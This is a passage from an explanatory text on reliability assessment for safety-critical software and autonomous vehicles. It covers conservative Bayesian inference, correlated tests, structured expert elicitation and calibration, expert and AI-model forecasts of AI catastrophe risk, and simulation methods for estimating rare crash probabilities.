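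The opposite mistake, using the prior that is worst for the bound to calculate the expected rate, is just as serious. After seven million miles, that prior gives an expected rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, about a fifth of the true worst-case value. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservatism in CBI as "relative, not absolute". It depends on the claim, the observations, the beliefs and the statistical model, so an assessor cannot choose one pessimistic prior at the start of a project and rely on it for every later decision.

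### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that each mile or demand is independent of the others. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that they believed this assumption makes a negligible difference when failures are rare or absent, but they called for further study. Later work showed that the difference can be very large.

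Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear protection system that must be shown to have a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. Besides the pfd, their model has a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If this is higher than the pfd, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. The assessor in their main example is only slightly sceptical of independence and gives such clustering a 5% probability.

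They repeated the calculation with three different priors for the pfd. Each time, the worst-case confidence at first stayed close to the value for independent tests. As more tests passed, it peaked and then fell towards zero, while the confidence calculated by assuming independence kept rising towards certainty.

In the most extreme form of clustering, the system either passes every test or fails every test. If the pfd is 10⁻⁴, the chance of passing them all is 0.9999, however many there are. Each additional success makes the alternatives less plausible, so extreme clustering eventually becomes the most plausible explanation with a non-zero pfd. Real tests can go wrong in much the same way if the test cases are all easy or the oracle that checks the answers cannot recognise a failure. Another 10,000 successes would then provide little evidence about the system.

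Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated how sensitive the results are to the assumption that tests are independent. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests, and the engineering goal is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the pfd is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

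If the system might contain no faults, confidence does not collapse, because a perfect system would also pass every test, but it stays below certainty. An assessor who starts out 70% sure that the system is perfect, and gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, can never become more than about 93% confident. Allowing for perfection helps with simple protection software, which could realistically be free of faults, but not with a network that recognises pedestrians.

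Oddly, a few failures can help the assessor gain confidence. If test results were perfectly correlated, a system could not fail once and then pass thousands of tests, so seeing this pattern rules out perfect correlation and allows confidence to grow again. It grows slowly because the assessor also has to make up for the failure itself, and each further failure adds considerably to the testing required.

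The fall to zero is the worst case and does not mean that successful tests are bad news. But it shows that a long run of successes provides little assurance until somebody has checked the test itself. Engineers could plant known faults in the software and confirm that the test reveals them. If an assessor has even a fraction of a per cent of doubt about independence, this check may be more useful than another 100,000 tests.

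### More detailed beliefs and more detailed records

Different versions of CBI originally needed separate proofs. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper gives a general solution for one common question, how likely a system is to handle its next m demands without failing. The assessor can divide the range of the pfd into any number of intervals and state a probability for each. The worst prior again puts all of an interval's probability at a single point, usually one of its ends. As the intervals become narrower, the result approaches the one from an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete prior.

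They used this solution to measure how much a complete prior adds. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the pfd lies below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. With these facts, the same confidence requires 46,861 failure-free demands in the worst case, about ten times as many. The reduction in testing from using the full uniform prior thus depends on details that few assessors could defend.

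After a failure, the assessor must state beliefs about at least three intervals. With only two, the worst-case probability of future success is zero, however many demands the system handles. Salako and Muhammad think it is a mistake to dismiss this result as too conservative, because it shows that the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a system that nearly always fails. The assessor can fix this with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

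Their paper also highlights a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about repairs. Keeping the whole record after a repair, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing is stricter than restarting the count from zero, although restarting seems cautious. Suppose that a program under the uniform prior fails on demand 1,000. If the count restarts, the program can pass at demand 5,602. Under the stricter rule, it must continue to demand 9,229 without another failure.

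The level of detail in the failure record also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can stop a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss.

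A log that records the type of each failure and one that records only "a failure" lead to the same result until the first failure, after which the results can be very different. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets its target and otherwise believes only that its total failure probability cannot be below a certain minimum. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This is because the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that monitors that meet the target fail only by missing dangers, in which case a single false alarm proves that this monitor does not meet it. If the log records only "a failure", the assessor cannot draw this conclusion, and a finite number of further successes restores the confidence.

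The less informative log therefore leads to the more favourable conclusion, even though the assessor reports the worst case both times. Salako and Muhammad warn that such claims can be dangerously optimistic. They propose justifying a separate minimum for each kind of failure, which can restore confidence even with the detailed log. Developers can make this possible by recording what the monitor saw and working out afterwards whether it was right to intervene. This is difficult because, once the car has braked, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not.

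### Where the prior confidence comes from

CBI reduces the prior to a few numbers, but someone still has to justify them, and θ strongly affects the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out, after long use, to be as safe as intended. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past projects, 90% confidence would require eight successes out of eight. But showing that even one earlier fleet had met a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles, so the history needed to justify θ does not exist for a goal this strict.

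One reply is that the goal can be much less strict. If the assessor is 90% sure that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers, instead of a hundred times, the required distance rises only from 69 million to 76 million miles. If the assessor is 90% sure that they are twice as safe, the distance is 137 million miles, half of RAND's figure. Evidence for these weaker beliefs is much easier to collect, and the assessor loses little by relying on them if the final claim is only that the cars match human drivers.

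Zhao and colleagues also expect much of the confidence to come from conventionally verified subsystems, such as an emergency stop. These are probably the strongest source of confidence currently available, but they cover only the dangers they can detect and prevent. If an emergency stop relies on the same neural network as the main system to notice a pedestrian, verifying the emergency stop's code does not show that it will stop the vehicle in time.

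For the network itself, the 2020 safety framework divides the probability of error into three parts. The first is error that arises because training did not find the best network the chosen architecture allows. The second arises because the architecture cannot achieve the best possible performance. The third is error that no classifier could avoid, for example because people disagree about what an image shows. The framework treats development as an attempt to reduce the first two parts to zero, and the assessor's prior belief as confidence that this attempt has succeeded. This gives the assessor specific questions to ask about a network, but the framework was proposed as an initial idea, and turning the answers into a defensible value of θ remains difficult.

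Replacing θ with a uniform or Jeffreys prior still brings in equally strong beliefs, which nobody has examined. A company that sends its cars onto public roads must already be fairly confident that they are safe, and CBI makes that confidence explicit, so a regulator can challenge it. Where experts disagree about θ, the assessor can use the lowest value they consider plausible, because a lower θ never increases the worst-case confidence. If the evidence supports a θ of no more than 0.5, the cars need 273 million fatality-free miles, almost as many as the rule of three requires.

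## Expert judgement as evidence about rare events

Conservative Bayesian inference requires a value for θ, the confidence before testing that a system meets its goal. Comparable systems with long safety records rarely exist, so θ usually comes from people who know the technology. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining such probabilities, or ranges for an unknown quantity. In an ordinary meeting, people tend to settle near the first number anyone mentions and to defer to senior colleagues. They may also agree that a failure is "unlikely" when one of them means 1 in 10 and another means 1 in 10,000.

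### Procedures for questioning experts

In the *Delphi method*, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions anonymously, without meeting, and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the experts revise their answers if they wish, and the cycle repeats, often for two or three rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, and the written reasons expose misunderstandings about the question. Agreement at the end is only weak evidence of accuracy, because people may move towards the middle of the group without learning anything.

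The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert first works alone and states the lowest plausible value of the quantity, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the limits first makes experts consider extreme values before they become attached to a best estimate. In experiments published in 2010, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that experts were less overconfident when they stated their own confidence in a range than when they had to give a range for a fixed confidence level. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers, which the facilitator averages, so the experts don't have to agree.

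The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) asks experts to agree on a single probability distribution. The experts receive a dossier of evidence and practise on other questions. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below) and quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and displays the results side by side. After a discussion, the group chooses the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Experts can accept this distribution without giving up their own opinions, but a persuasive member or a clumsy facilitator can distort it.

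Roger Cooke's *classical model* relies on measurement instead of discussion. As well as the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If pᵢ stands for these expected shares, sᵢ for the shares actually observed and N for the number of test questions, the analyst calculates:

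2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Suppose that for one expert, the four intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of ten true answers. The result is 1.5 and the score is 0.68. For a second expert, whose ranges are too narrow, the intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. The result is 15 and the score is 0.002. The analyst weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen threshold get no weight. If these two experts were equally informative and both passed the threshold, the first would get about 380 times as much weight as the second.

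### From one expert's range to a distribution

An engineer answering the IDEA questions might say that a pedestrian detector's pfd lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, with a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 and 80% confidence in the range. The range spans a factor of 100, so it is easier to work in base-10 logarithms, where the limits are −5 and −3 and the best estimate is −4. If the analyst chooses a normal distribution centred on −4, 80% of it lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is 1/1.28, or 0.78. Under this distribution, the 90% range runs from about 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 520, and the pfd has a 0.5% chance of exceeding 1 in 100.

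The mean of this distribution, which is the probability of failure on the next demand, is about 1 in 2,000. That is five times the engineer's best estimate, because the few very high values raise the mean far more than the low values reduce it. The mean is also very sensitive to overconfidence. If the engineer's range had only a 50% chance of containing the true value, the standard deviation would be 1.48 and the mean, after discarding impossible values above 1, would be about 1 in 120. That is 16 times higher, with the same best estimate and limits. Much of this higher mean comes from values above the engineer's upper limit, where the analyst chose the shape of the curve.

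### Combining experts who disagree

If one expert gives a probability of 1 in 100 and another gives 1 in 1,000,000, their arithmetic average is about 1 in 200. This average would hardly change if the second expert had said 1 in a billion. An alternative is to average the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The experts' odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999,999, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of 1 to √(99 × 999,999). This is a probability of about 1 in 9,950, about 50 times lower than the arithmetic average.

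The arithmetic average is right if the assessor thinks one of the experts is correct but cannot tell which. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same number and make errors of similar size on a logarithmic scale. When experts' estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, the experts probably have incompatible beliefs about how the system fails, so the arithmetic average seems better, and it is also more cautious.

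Taking the arithmetic average of experts' probabilities gives a lot of influence to any expert who gives a high probability. If nine experts say one in a million and the tenth says 1 in 100, the arithmetic average is about 1 in 1,000, the log-odds average is about 1 in 400,000 and the median is one in a million. Averaging log-odds has the opposite weakness, because a single expert who says zero makes the combined probability zero. An assessor can also report the range of opinions without combining them.

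Testing can settle some disagreements between experts. Suppose one expert puts the probability of failure per demand at 1 in 100, another puts it at one in a million, and the assessor gives them equal weight. The system then handles 1,000 demands without failing. If the first expert were right, the chance of this would be 0.004%. The assessor should therefore give almost all the weight to the second expert, and the combined probability falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 700,000. But if the experts had said one in a million and one in a billion, the same test would have left their weights almost unchanged. Expert judgement therefore matters most when the probabilities are very low, because that is where testing can do least to correct it.

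### How well calibrated experts are

In studies that use Cooke's model, every panel answers test questions, which show how often the experts' ranges contain the truth. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), examined 33 studies commissioned since 2006, with about 320 experts in total. About 70% of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that someone is well calibrated. A score above that threshold is not strong evidence of good calibration, because ten or so questions often fail to reveal moderate overconfidence.

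Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the collection to 530 experts and 580 test questions in *Expert Forecasting With and Without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (2021). To test whether luck could explain why some experts did better, they compared the real panels with panels made by shuffling experts at random. The shuffled panels almost never reproduced the real differences in performance, so some experts seem to be consistently better than others.

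They also compared ways of producing a single best estimate. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median was 46% better than averaging the experts' medians. Weighting the distributions by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the experts' stated uncertainty, which doesn't require test questions.

In 2008, Robert Clemen raised the main objection to the early evidence for performance weighting, which was that analysts had used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When the same questions were used for both, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest, performance weighting still scored higher in 26 studies, on a measure that combines calibration with informativeness.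 But the performance-weighted combinations were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. Giving up calibration for narrower ranges is questionable in safety work, where a range that is too narrow can exclude the dangerous values.

Another difficulty is that the test questions have to resemble the question of interest. An engineer's answers to questions about the measured error rates of earlier networks would help show how well the engineer judges ordinary error rates. They would reveal much less about whether the engineer can tell a fatal failure rate of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻⁹, and the test cannot include questions about such low rates because nobody knows the true answers.

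### Why skill may not carry over to very small probabilities

Forecasters can be well calibrated over a wide range of ordinary events. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes an analysis of about a million questions from three prediction markets and the forecasting site Metaculus. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. But the researchers also found systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas, which was not visible in the overall average.

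Good average calibration can hide errors about extremes in the same way. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows mathematically that the standard definitions of calibration do not guarantee reliable forecasts of extreme events, and proposes a separate test for them. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing little. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which combined the forecasts of more than 2,300 experts on 166 political events, notes that an event's long-run frequency is a naive forecast that adds little information. An assessor who assigned every new network the average failure rate of past networks might be well calibrated but unable to tell which networks were dangerous.

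Common scoring rules hardly penalise large relative errors in small probabilities. One of them, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 is wrong by a factor of 100 but scores only about 0.0001 worse on average than one who gives the true chance. If the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.01 worse on average, a penalty a hundred times as large, and so would do worse in a contest than the first forecaster.

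People also learn less from experience about rare events. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance will almost always happen once or not at all in 100 trials, so its observed frequency will be zero or at least ten times too high. An event with an even chance will nearly always happen between 35 and 65 times. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) concludes that absolute errors are smaller for rare events but relative errors are larger, and that someone aware of this might sensibly assign rare events a higher probability than their own estimate.

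The best-known research on forecasting skill identified *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors criticised it as an unsuitable basis for assessing extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the programme was designed not for that purpose but to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that would resolve quickly. They aim to predict events correctly with few false alarms, whereas Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a threat to the whole system, and they see the two approaches as complementary. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, likewise regard ordinary tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk, where feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

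A partial remedy is to ask experts for a confidence level, such as θ in conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), instead of a tiny probability. People have practice with figures around 80% or 90%, although the assessor still cannot check the answer against outcomes.

### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Two large panels have recently estimated the risk of disasters caused by AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise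 their own.

The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people, and the estimate for cyberattacks and weapons was 21%. With "pragmatic" measures, both figures fell to 12%, and every risk stayed at 5% or more. The experts had to decide for themselves what counted as pragmatic, so some may have had quite different policies in mind.

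These percentages are averages of the experts' opinions, and Saeri and colleagues say they are not calibrated frequencies. Readers also cannot simply combine them. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the panel did not estimate this combined chance, and several of the risks could lead to the same disaster.

The selection of experts may have raised the figures. They rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some had nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited through their database or participants' referrals completed the survey. People who worry about a risk are probably more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add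 that their participants were specialists without a record of accurate forecasting.

The second panel gave much lower probabilities for a much more extreme event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a group of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave it a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

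Much of the difference between the panels' estimates comes from how each panel defined a catastrophe. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, an irreversible authoritarian takeover or a global loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some AI risks already caused more damage than that every year. They note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which required about 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030.

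The second panel's answers also vary greatly with the threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. That is 31 times the figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date.

| Harm caused by AI | Panel | Period | Probability |
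|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Institute's experts (median) | By 2050 | 62% |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | Delphi experts (mean) | Late 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% |
| Death of more than 10% of the population | Institute's experts (median) | By 2050 | 2% |
| Death of more than 10% of the population | Institute's experts (median) | By 2030 | 0.3% |

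Different thresholds do not seem to explain the whole gap between the estimates. The institute's experts also gave a one in four chance that the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen by 2031, if it happened by 2050 at all. Together with the 62%, this implies a chance of very roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, over a slightly shorter period, to more serious harm from just one kind of risk. However, their definition included harms, such as loss of privacy, that need not involve a single event. The Delphi result is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the institute reports medians.

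Estimates also depend heavily on what the experts assume about progress in AI. The institute's median expert puts the chance of the largest catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if language models had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. An assessor who quotes either figure without the assumption behind it could be wrong by a factor of five, even if the experts were right.

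Small changes of wording can alter what respondents are estimating. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of an error over how it had framed one question, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The question concerned how other people would later judge the outcome, and a forecast of that judgement is not the same as a probability that the outcome will occur.

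Discussion does not necessarily bring experts' estimates closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of domain experts concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

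Yet when the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the groups gave probabilities of 40% and 30%. Their disagreement was therefore largely about timing and which outcomes to count. Engineers can reduce similar confusion by defining the failure, the conditions and the period exactly before asking anyone for a probability.

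### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make such estimates too. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that reports the median of four leading models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a 0.47% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the population by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and their median was three times that of the human experts. Each model also forecast how capable the best AI would be six months later. When the models assumed that capability would reach the upper quartile of their own forecasts, their risk estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

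Automation lets the institute ask hundreds of questions about different dates and thresholds, and repeat the exercise whenever circumstances change. But the four models are not independent experts. They learned from overlapping text, much of it written by the people whose opinions the assessor might want to check, and they may share the same mistakes. If so, taking the median of their answers corrects for individual errors but not for shared ones.

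The case for taking the models seriously rests on their results with ordinary questions. Twice in 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. In the spring contest, both teams answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had trailed by 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was only 0.26 points, again not significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

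*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. In September, AI systems took the first two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the cup before.

Results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, are harder to interpret. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had not taken part for two years. Good Judgment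 sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another objection is that entrants can see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten that price. A system could therefore do well by staying close to it. No market of comparable quality exists for the chance that a particular network will fail catastrophically.

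### What short-term accuracy can show about catastrophes

The Metaculus results are good evidence that AI systems can forecast events over a few months, and an assessor could reasonably use them for such forecasts. The results are much weaker evidence that AI systems can forecast rare catastrophes. The questions were about company results, elections and similar events, which have plenty of recent news and often a long history. In the spring contest, Metaculus told its own bots to remember that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sensible advice for most questions, but a forecaster who always predicted no change would also be right on every question about a catastrophe until one happened.

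In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including many short-term questions. Of the 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong…* reports that the typical individual failed to beat a rule that simply predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of all the forecasts did considerably better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the rule.

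The forecasters were least accurate about the areas that changed fastest. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on three other tests. One surprise would not prove poor calibration, since events with a probability of 2.3% should sometimes happen, but the four underestimates together suggest a shared error about how quickly AI would improve. Most estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI also depend on an assumption about how quickly it will improve.

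The institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so their record gives little help in choosing between a high estimate and a low one. Short-term accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, and the next group will resolve in 2030.

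Nobody has yet shown whether AI forecasters differ from people in this respect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as an open problem how much worse they will do on less conventional questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened first. Researchers can test forecasts on many of these questions within months, but they could not realistically wait long enough to test a forecast of one in a million per year.

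## Simulating rare failures of perception and driving systems

A simulator can run millions of traffic encounters quickly and without injuring anyone. The simplest method is *plain sampling*, also called Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws encounters at random from the operational profile, runs each one, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true probability of failure is p, the typical error after n runs, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% requires about 100 failures.

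If p is 10⁻⁶, that takes 100 million runs. At one second each, they would take one computer more than three years, and retraining the network would mean repeating them all. Showing only that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million runs without a failure, by the rule of three. Two older statistical methods, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, can greatly reduce these numbers.

### Importance sampling

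In *importance sampling*, the tester makes dangerous encounters more common than they really are and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x in the operational profile, and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure counts with a weight of P(x)/q(x), so the estimate after n runs is:

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 if it does not.

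Suppose the driver in front brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the automated car hits the vehicle in front in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true probability of a crash is then 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The tester makes the driver in front brake hard in half of all runs, so each resulting crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. 20,000 runs should produce about 10,000 cases of hard braking and 100 crashes. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is 10⁻⁶, and its typical error is 10%. Plain sampling would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

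In real traffic, q is hard to choose. An encounter consists of many decisions by several drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. With a poor choice of q, a few runs can have enormous weights and make the estimate useless.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make this choice. It controls the simulated traffic around the car and sets which vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, when, and with what probability. Otherwise, the vehicles behave like the human drivers in recorded traffic. Most moments in traffic involve no danger and contain no information about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all the time steps failed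 to learn.

In their basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs in natural traffic, and in about one run in 310 in the trained traffic. The researchers also ran 234 million simulations of natural traffic, and the crash rate from those runs agreed with the weighted estimate from the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took about 91,000 runs in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. For 25-kilometre trips, the trained traffic reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 940.

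Feng and colleagues also put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks and surrounded it with computer-generated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

### Tests of complete driving systems

Members of the same group have since turned the method into a proposed safety test for independent assessors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran a newer version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. They estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had been looking for. For example, when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout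 at a particular position relative to Autoware's vehicle, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

*TeraSim* (2025) reported an earlier estimate from the same simulator of 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, which it described as about 2,000 times the human rate. More than half of the difference between the two ratios arises because the earlier work used a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles and the later one used 3.00.

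Autoware crashes often enough that plain sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles, so these results provide little evidence of how the method performs when failures are rare. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) better tests whether such searches work on a reliable system, using the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the paper's scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position.

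Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. The researchers tried two search methods, with 1,000 training runs each. *Adaptive stress testing* rewards a learning agent for choosing position errors that cause a collision, and rewards it more if the errors are likely. It caused collisions in 95% of 300 further runs, but tended to find variations on a single pattern. The other method trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused collisions in only 3% of its 300 runs, but those collisions were more varied and involved much more probable errors.

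Both searches were designed to make the truck crash, so neither percentage is its probability of failure. Warner and colleagues do not report that probability, and the 2,000 plain runs support only a 95% upper bound of 0.15% per cut-in, under the assumed position errors. Developers can fix the failures that such searches find, but an assessor also needs to know how often they would occur.

### Multilevel splitting

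*Multilevel splitting* divides the path to a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For example, a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ can be split into six steps, each with probability 0.1 given the previous one. The method needs a score that measures how close an input came to causing a failure. For an image classifier, the score can be the network's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the right one. The classifier fails when this score reaches zero.

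Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and calculate their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
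4. Alter each copy in a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the threshold. The rules for accepting steps keep the copies distributed as random inputs above the threshold would be.
5. Repeat from step 2, with a higher threshold each time, until the threshold reaches zero. In the last round, count the share of inputs that cause a failure.
6. Multiply the surviving shares from all the rounds.

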